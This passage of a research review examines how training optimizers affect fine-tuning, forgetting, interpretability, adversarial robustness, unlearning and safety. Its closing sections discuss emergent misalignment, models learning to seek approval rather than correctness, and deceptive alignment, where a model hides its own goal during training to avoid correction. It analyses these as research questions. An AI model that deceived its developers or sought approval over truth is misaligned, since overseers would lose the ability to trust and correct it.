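where $c$ is a constant and the inner dimension of $BA$ is small, here 8. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, $B$ and $A$ contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. LoRA reduced the gap between the two optimizers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% for the Adam-pretrained one.

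But a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. On the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA gave worse perplexity with either optimizer than Muon did when it changed all the weights. The gap closed mainly because Adam lost more than Muon. The results for Llama 2, an Adam-pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, are also mixed:

| Fine-tuning method | Math | Code | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 61.66% | 35.57% | 67.52% |
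| Muon, all weights | 57.37% | 34.35% | 67.57% |
| Adam, LoRA | 59.64% | 27.85% | 67.37% |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.57% | 29.47% | 67.40% |

LoRA helped Muon in math, but both optimizers did much worse in code. Varying the rank of LoRA's correction tests the explanation better. In math, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks. At high ranks, where LoRA resembles ordinary fine-tuning, Muon got worse while Adam kept improving.

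### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can also erase earlier knowledge. In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama 2 on math lowered the model's average score on five commonsense tests from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model fine-tuned with Muon learned less math and also forgot more. These experiments can't show whether Muon did worse because it didn't match the pretraining optimizer or because it is generally weaker at fine-tuning, since there is no Muon-pretrained Llama 2 for comparison.

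Liu, Wang and Zhang (*Optimizer-Model Consistency*, 2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models with different optimizers, including Muon and AdamW, and fine-tuned them on math, code or instructions. For the same progress on the new task, models forgot least when pretraining and fine-tuning used the same optimizer. This was true for both Muon and AdamW, so Muon's weakness alone can't explain the result.

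Their explanation starts with the activations. Models trained with AdamW had sparser activations, meaning that a few coordinates carried more of the total size. If an update changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, Liu and colleagues approximate the damage to earlier knowledge as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the layer's inputs $x$ from the pretraining data. Suppose that an Adam-like update adds 0.1 to each of the 100 weights leading to one output. If the input has a single active coordinate of size 1, the output changes by 0.1. If the input has the same length but is 0.1 in every coordinate, the output changes by 1. Updates of this kind are therefore less harmful to a model with sparse activations, which is what pretraining with AdamW tends to produce. The full argument relies on several approximations, including treating Adam as sign descent.

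Liu and colleagues disagree with using LoRA as the remedy. For every model trained with LoRA, they found a fully fine-tuned version that learned the new task at least as well and forgot less. Lowering the learning rate was often enough to achieve this.

They also found that Muon's lead from pretraining could disappear. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a loss of 3.200 on the math data, compared with 3.510 for AdamW. After each model was fine-tuned with its own optimizer, Muon was slightly worse on math. To find out why, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens in random order, which a model can only memorize. They then tested how often each model reproduced the next token of its training text:

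| Optimizer | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.310 |

Models trained with Muon memorized the most nonsense and had the lowest loss, but they reproduced ordinary text worst. The ability that helped Muon-trained models recall rare people in the biography experiment may also make them store meaningless sequences. The test used only training text, so it doesn't measure how well the models would handle new sentences.

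### Is there a lasting cost?

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers from the general strengths of each optimizer. They pretrained seven 1.2-billion-parameter models, choosing at random between a Muon update and an AdamW update at each step. The probability of choosing Muon differed for each model, from 0% to 100%. They then fine-tuned every model on a broad mixture of tasks using each of the same seven probabilities, with three runs per combination.

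From each score they subtracted the average effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning methods. If using the same method in both stages helps, matched combinations should have a positive remainder. The remainder was −0.2 points for AdamW in both stages and +0.2 for Muon in both, about the size of the variation between runs. Using more Muon in fine-tuning generally raised scores, whatever the pretraining method. When Zhao and colleagues instead continued training on the same kind of data as in pretraining, matching helped at a fixed learning rate, but the advantage disappeared after they tuned the rate for each combination.

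They conclude that developers can choose the two optimizers largely independently. Their longer pretraining runs make this less certain. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Gain from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
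| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 |

Both models gained about equally from fine-tuning with Muon after short pretraining runs, but only the Muon-pretrained model gained after long ones. The gains differ by 3.0 points, far more than the variation between fine-tuning runs, so using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning may matter more as pretraining gets longer. However, each row has only one pretrained model, so the difference could be specific to these models.

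In fine-tuning runs on models that others had pretrained with AdamW, Muon had the higher average score in five of six cases. It led by 3.0 points on Llama 2, where the earlier study had found Muon worse at math. The two results may differ because that study fine-tuned on one task at a time. On the newer Qwen models, the two optimizers were nearly equal.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that models forget less of the pretraining data when they are fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, although this didn't improve benchmark scores. The Muon-pretrained models also kept their lead after fine-tuning with AdamW, but that lead may reflect their lower pretraining loss rather than different features.

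### Reinforcement learning

Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers and receive rewards for good ones. Earlier studies, each based on single runs, had disagreed about whether Muon does worse than AdamW at this stage. Zhao and colleagues trained four models on 35,000 math problems, with three runs per optimizer. On a standard math test, the smaller Qwen3 model improved from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and to 78.2% with Muon. For all four models, the differences between optimizers were within the variation between runs.

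The choice of pretraining optimizer showed more clearly in how much the 1.2-billion-parameter models forgot. After reinforcement learning, the AdamW-pretrained model's loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.008 when the reinforcement learning used AdamW and by 0.012 when it used Muon. The Muon-pretrained model's loss had risen by 0.038 and 0.040, respectively. All these increases are small, and one pretrained model of each kind isn't enough to establish a general rule. Zhao and colleagues found that forgetting depended less on the optimizer used for reinforcement learning than on how much reinforcement learning had changed the model's answers.

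## Interpretability and safety: what has been tested and what is inferred

Developers of large models chose Muon mainly for speed and stability. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also judge optimizers by the solutions they produce, and design new ones to find solutions with chosen properties. Safety could be one such property, although the paper's examples concern forgetting and sparsity.

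### Designing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues start with convex problems, where the loss has a single valley. Every working optimizer ends at the bottom, so only speed matters. A neural network's loss has many valleys, but researchers have kept judging optimizers mostly by speed. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer and the data determine which of these training can reach. For example, a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, but if the gradient vanishes on the way to some function, training never reaches it.

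The main experiment used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo to train a small network on three versions of MNIST, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Each optimizer was tuned separately, all three started from the same weights in each of ten trials, and every task used early stopping. At the end, the Shampoo-trained network did best on average over the three tasks, so it had forgotten the least. Its activations also had the lowest effective rank.

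The researchers had expected this result. Gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so several weights move to correct the same error and together they overshoot. Shampoo partly accounts for how weights vary together, which should reduce the overshooting. Each task would then occupy fewer directions and interfere less with the others.

The low rank is surprising because Muon usually raised the effective rank in other experiments, and Shampoo without accumulated history takes the same step as Muon. Early stopping may explain part of the difference, since the three optimizers may have run for different numbers of steps. The experiment doesn't vary rank separately from the optimizer, so it can't show that low rank prevents forgetting.

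Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer built for sparsity, meaning that most weights end up near zero and engineers can remove them. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight $\theta$ by $\phi|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$ with $\alpha>1$ and trains $\phi$ instead. They propose leaving the weights as they are and scaling the gradient $g$ of each one:

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,|\theta|^{\beta}g .$$

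For very small steps, the two methods are equivalent if $\beta=2-2/\alpha$. At $\beta=1$, a weight of 0.01 changes a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. A one-layer linear model trained this way follows $d\theta/dt=\theta(\lambda-\theta)$, the same equation under which a two-layer network learns strong features first. An optimizer can therefore create a bias that otherwise comes from the architecture, but training is slower and $\beta$ needs careful tuning.

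Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, developed an optimizer that engineers can set anywhere between gradient descent and Muon. It raises each singular value of the gradient to a power $p$ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives gradient descent and 0 gives Muon. With $p=1/3$, singular values of 10 and 1 become 2.15 and 1. In the two-layer linear model, the feature equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta^{(1+p)/2}(\lambda-\theta)^p .$$

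When features of strength 4 and 1 both start at 0.01, the network has learned 62% of the weak feature by the time it has learned half of the strong one, compared with 4% under gradient flow and 100% under spectral descent.

Dong and Sawin designed this rule to improve fine-tuning and didn't test it on any safety property. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school math problems and gave it eight attempts at each test problem. It solved 48.3% with the new rule, 46.4% with AdamW and 41.8% with Muon. Muon also came last on a model they had pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't be the only reason for its weak result.

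### Objections: other causes, tuning and cost

Engineers might be able to get the same biases by changing the architecture or the data instead of the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues accept that a change of optimizer can often be rewritten as a change of the model's parameters, but they argue that one form may be much easier to use than the other. They add that someone who fine-tunes a finished model can change the optimizer but not the architecture. They also anticipate the objection that networks should learn from data, not from built-in biases. They answer that every training setup already has biases, so researchers might as well understand and use them.

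These replies don't establish how much the optimizer matters compared with other factors. In the outlier experiments, for example, a new architecture reduced the damage from rounding about as much as SOAP did.

Differences between optimizers might also disappear with better tuning. Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*, tuned the learning rate for models with 1.2 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.516 with AdamW and 2.514 with Muon. But equal losses don't imply equal features, as the position paper argues. Muon's lead in effective rank nearly vanished in the larger of two GPT-2 models, which is a stronger sign that the differences might disappear, although one run per optimizer at that size can't establish a trend.

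The most practical objection is the added training time. SGD avoids outlier features, but it needed 16 times as many steps in a small transformer, which would be impractical for a large model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers, with five pairs of runs for each. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. When they trained for the same amount of time, AdamW did better on the language models, because the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time.

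Muon was also more sensitive to poor settings. With a single randomly chosen configuration, the expected performance loss relative to the best was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. How much Muon slows training depends on the model and the software, and the slowdown was only about 2% in the outlier-free language model. A slower optimizer is also easier to justify for fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining.

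### Reading coordinates, probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to find out what it computes. The simplest method is to examine one coordinate at a time, which works only if features lie close to the coordinate axes. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons form a privileged basis with any optimizer. No such function acts on the residual stream, and a main reason to expect a privileged basis there is that Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

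In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how meaningful single coordinates are in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another, using some sentences to find the match and others to test it. They then rotated the coordinates at random and repeated the test. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models.

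The original coordinates also matched brain activity and linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, better than randomly rotated ones did, but a rotation chosen to maximize the match did better still. Reading single coordinates therefore recovers slightly more than reading random directions, but far less than is possible. The study compares finished models from different families, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from Adam.

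Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that detects a feature from its direction in the activations. A probe with weights $w$ computes $w^\top x$, and rotating both $x$ and $w$ changes neither this output nor the length of $w$. A probe with a penalty on squared weights therefore works equally well in any basis. But a penalty on absolute weights, which researchers use to find small sets of important coordinates, depends on the basis. For a probe of length 1 in a space with 768 coordinates, this penalty is 1 if the feature lies along one coordinate and about 28 if it is spread evenly over all of them. A probe with this penalty can easily miss a feature in a model without a privileged basis.

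A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k,$$

where most of the strengths $f_k(x)$ are zero for any given input. The directions $d_k$ can point anywhere, so an SAE doesn't need a privileged basis. Outliers can still get in its way, because it minimizes the squared error. If one of 768 coordinates is 20 times as large as the rest, it accounts for 34% of the vector's squared size. The constant $b$ can absorb an outlier that is the same for every input, but otherwise the SAE has to spend some of its features on it. Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, which might itself pull the directions toward the coordinates.

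*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and treats its residual stream as having roughly no privileged basis. For 82% of the SAE features examined, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A random sample of neurons was also harder to interpret than a sample of SAE features. The SAE directions therefore reveal much that single neurons don't. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) mentions early evidence that SAE features line up with outlier coordinates, but leaves a proper test to future work.

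Some special directions probably don't depend on the optimizer. Guda took the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the token a model is about to predict, and scrambled the strongest directions of variation perpendicular to it. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling random directions didn't change the output until about the 23rd token on average. This structure depends on the model's predictions rather than on fixed coordinates, so removing outliers by changing the optimizer wouldn't necessarily remove it.

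### Weight decay and sparse autoencoders

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* examines how training settings affect SAEs, using 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic signs. Weight decay had the largest effect. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features when weight decay was below about 0.01, but used diverse features when it was higher. In deep layers, SAEs whose features each had a clearer single meaning also preserved more of the network's performance.

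The abstract doesn't list the optimizer among the varied settings, so the result doesn't show that weight decay matters more than the optimizer. The threshold may also depend on the optimizer, because weight decay acts sooner at SGD's higher learning rates. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps to have its full effect, so a smaller weight decay would hardly matter in a short run.

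### Do Adam and Muon produce different circuits?

A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. The most direct comparison of circuits is the one by Wang on modular addition, where Muon-trained networks lacked AdamW's few dominant wave frequencies. Wang also scored how concentrated the frequencies were in the embeddings:

| Rule for the hidden matrices | Concentration score |
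|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.085 |
| Muon with one polynomial round | 0.069 |
| Muon without its scale factor | 0.025 |
| Muon | 0.022 |

If the score is the usual sum of squared shares, its inverse estimates how many of the 48 frequencies the embeddings use, which would be about 12 with AdamW and 45 with Muon. A single polynomial round gives an intermediate score, which suggests that orthogonalization causes the difference. Researchers who know the few-frequency circuit from AdamW-trained networks might therefore not find it in a network trained with Muon.

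The equal frequencies in the trained embeddings may be left over from random initialization, since random embeddings also contain all frequencies equally. Training changed the embeddings by about their own initial size, but weight decay could have caused that change by shrinking them almost to zero, which would leave the frequencies equal. Inspecting individual neurons, or removing single frequencies and measuring how much performance drops, would be a better test.

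No published study appears to compare SAE features or circuits between matched Adam-trained and Muon-trained language models. The differences in outliers and rank are reasons to check interpretability tools on Muon-trained models, but they aren't evidence that the tools work better or worse there.

### Adversarial attacks after ordinary training

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often in ways people can't see, so that the network makes a mistake. Such attacks are a harder test than the random damage in Ruan and colleagues' experiments, because the attacker looks for the most harmful change.

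For a linear model, we can calculate the worst case exactly. If the attacker may change the input by at most $\varepsilon$, measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, the output can change by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Even in the small example at the start of the report, neither optimizer is safer against every attack. Gradient descent stopped at weights (1.2, 0.4) and the rule with equal steps at (1, 1). If $\varepsilon$ limits the ordinary length of the change to the input ($\ell_2$), the output can change by up to $1.26\varepsilon$ with gradient descent and $1.41\varepsilon$ with equal steps. If every coordinate may change by $\varepsilon$ ($\ell_\infty$), the output can change by up to $1.6\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Gradient descent is safer in both cases. But if $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the maximums are $1.2\varepsilon$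 and $\varepsilon$, so equal steps are safer.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each and averaged the results over three runs. The networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but those trained with SGD were the most robust on every dataset to random noise and to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

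The proposed explanation is that natural images contain faint patterns, often at high frequencies, that a network can ignore without losing accuracy. Training therefore hardly constrains how the network responds to them. Sign descent takes full steps even where the gradient is small, so it can give these patterns large weights, which an attacker can then exploit. Consistent with this explanation, the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often had larger Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

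Earlier results were less consistent. In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 were most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks when trained with SGD with momentum, and least robust when trained with plain SGD. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, networks trained with SGD with momentum were the least robust. Ma and colleagues' experiments provide good support for SGD's advantage over Adam, but that advantage may depend on the details of training.

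### Adversarial training

Engineers who need robust networks usually train them on attacked inputs. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers this way on CIFAR-10, using SGD, AdamW and Muon. The table shows percent accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks after training on such attacks. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on a small validation set, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

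| Network | SGD, best | AdamW, best | Muon, best | SGD, last | AdamW, last | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 | 25.6 | 6.1 | 23.0 |

Muon did best on the two larger convolutional networks and SGD on the transformers. AdamW's poor results on the transformers are weak evidence about robustness, because these networks had barely learned the task and classified fewer than 20% of even the ordinary images correctly. The type of network mattered more than the choice between SGD and Muon, which supports the objection about architecture.

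Robustness to one attack often didn't carry over to others. When Yan and colleagues used Muon to train WRN-34-20 on both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the network's accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks was 47.7% at the best checkpoint but 11.1% at the end of training. On ImageNet, networks trained with SGD resisted both kinds of attack on 20.2% of the images, compared with 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues caution that they had little computing power for tuning at this scale.

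The paper also proves a robustness guarantee based on the limit that weight decay places on Muon's singular values. But with the paper's weight decay of 0.0005, that limit is about 2,000 per layer. Two layers at this limit could turn an input change of 0.5 into an output change of 2 million, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The measured accuracies are much better evidence of robustness.

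### Unlearning

Unlearning removes selected knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous instructions, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge often returns if someone fine-tunes the model on a few related examples or rounds its weights to save memory. Rounding can undo small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14, both values round to 0.1 at the nearest tenth.

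Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, tested whether the optimizer affects how well unlearning lasts. They made 7-billion-parameter models forget Harry Potter books or news articles, changing the optimizer but not the unlearning objective. Most of the models forgot the text roughly equally well before their weights were rounded to 4 bits. After rounding, much more of the text returned with ordinary Adam than with a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each step. Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss, did even worse than ordinary Adam. *SOUL* (2024) had found that such second-order methods make unlearning more effective, but acknowledged that its robustness needed more testing.

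The most lasting results came from a method that doesn't compute gradients. It shifts the weights a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g=\frac{f(\theta+\mu u)-f(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u .$$

Averaging this over many directions estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which also depends on the loss at nearby weights, so the solution should tolerate small changes to the weights. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on the removed text, models trained this way recovered the least of it. However, they had forgotten less of it before fine-tuning, and they had lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

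Switching between Adam and a gradient-free method every 20 steps removed knowledge effectively and made it hard to restore. Lang and colleagues confirmed this for hazardous biology knowledge, which they tried to restore by training on 40 examples. When they trained on these examples for longer, the knowledge was hardest to restore if it had been removed with the gradient-free method alone.

The sign-based optimizers helped unlearning withstand rounding of the weights, but only occasionally helped it withstand fine-tuning. Lang and colleagues argue that compressing the steps makes the weights less sensitive to rounding. This explanation is questionable because the optimizer compresses each step, not the weights, and the sum of many steps need not lie on a coarse grid. Larger changes to the weights would also explain the result, and earlier research found that a higher learning rate protects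 unlearning against rounding. The experiments don't include Muon, Shampoo or SOAP, so they don't show how the optimizers now used to train large models compare.

### Emergent misalignment and the durability of safety training

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Later fine-tuning may also weaken a model's safety training. No published experiment appears to compare optimizers on either problem, but some studies have varied other training settings.

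Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that learned the task equally well but behaved better outside it. The differences they found shrank as they tested more answers. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, whatever the schedule.

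Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its narrow task. Stopping early prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. With medical data, early stopping also avoided a related problem, the spread of untruthful answers, in 67% of cases. A comparison of optimizers would therefore have to use models that had learned the narrow task equally well. If the models were compared after equal numbers of steps, a faster optimizer could look more dangerous simply because it had trained past the useful stopping point.

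*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* and other studies found that switching optimizers after pretraining can disrupt a model's earlier knowledge, which is the nearest evidence we have about safety training. Fine-tuning a Muon-trained model with Adam might therefore weaken its safety training more than fine-tuning it with Muon would, but this is an inference. Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, often from few examples, and this behavior may not fade in the same way as facts. To test this directly, researchers could give matched models the same safety training, fine-tune them on harmless data with each optimizer, and compare how often they refuse harmful requests at equal progress on the new task.

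### Inference: shortcuts and the intended goal

The remaining arguments are inferences from experiments that didn't measure safety. For example, a model that learns from human approval could learn to give correct answers or answers that people like. The two usually coincide in training, so approval-seeking could act as a shortcut. In the planted-feature experiments, the optimizer changed whether a network followed a shortcut feature or the intended one. It might similarly affect whether a model learns to seek approval or to be correct.

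The direction of the effect in language models is unknown. In those experiments it depended on the strength of the shortcut, and nobody can yet measure whether "what people like" is a stronger feature than "what is correct" in a language model's training data. Finding the intended feature with a probe wouldn't show that the model uses it, because networks often represented the feature without using it. Researchers would have to test the model in situations where the two goals conflict.

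### Inference: rare items and memorized data

Wang and colleagues found that Muon-trained models recalled invented people who appeared rarely in the training data far better than Adam-trained models did. A language model trained with Muon might therefore memorize more private details that occur only a few times in its data. Removing dangerous information from the training data could also become harder, because the few documents that are missed might have more effect. But the model might also learn more from rare examples of good behavior.

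The biography experiment used direct questions about facts from the models' training data. Extracting a secret from a large model is much harder. To test the inference, researchers could insert random strings into the training text at different frequencies and train matched models with Muon and AdamW. They could then measure how often each model reproduces the strings, after equal training and at equal loss.

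### Inference: simplicity and deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure in which a model has a goal of its own but behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that a preference for simple solutions could favor such models. Many long-term goals, including very simple ones, would give a model a reason to behave well in training. A goal that matches the developers' aims may be more complicated.

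The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in 2023 that the saving in complexity is probably small. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a related argument that deception is likely because so many goals would lead to it. They pointed out that counting solutions this way would also predict that networks memorize their training data instead of generalizing.

Hubinger's argument for expecting deception assumes that training favors simple solutions, and the choice of optimizer may affect how far this is true. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that Muon lacks the simplicity bias of gradient descent. If training with Muon favors simple solutions less, this weakens both Hubinger's argument and simplicity arguments for expecting honesty, such as the argument that behaving well everywhere is simpler than behaving well only in training.

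This inference is weak because "simple" has a different meaning in the optimizer experiments than in Hubinger's argument. In the experiments, it describes features with large singular values, or solutions of low rank. In Hubinger's argument, it describes a goal that the network can encode with little information. A goal could be simple in one sense and not in the other.

How much the optimizer matters also depends on where the preference for simplicity comes from. The optimizer may hardly matter if most weights that fit the data compute simple functions anyway, but it could matter a lot if the preference comes from the path of training. In the routing task, SGD found a shared rule while spectral descent memorized, which supports the training-path explanation, but only for one small network.

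Hubinger also considered the case where the outcome depends on the order in which a model learns things. A model that understands its training process before it acquires the intended goal could start to deceive its developers early. Muon tends to learn features together, which could change that order. But nobody knows whether a goal or an understanding of training behaves like a strong or a weak feature, so we can't tell from current evidence which optimizer would be safer.
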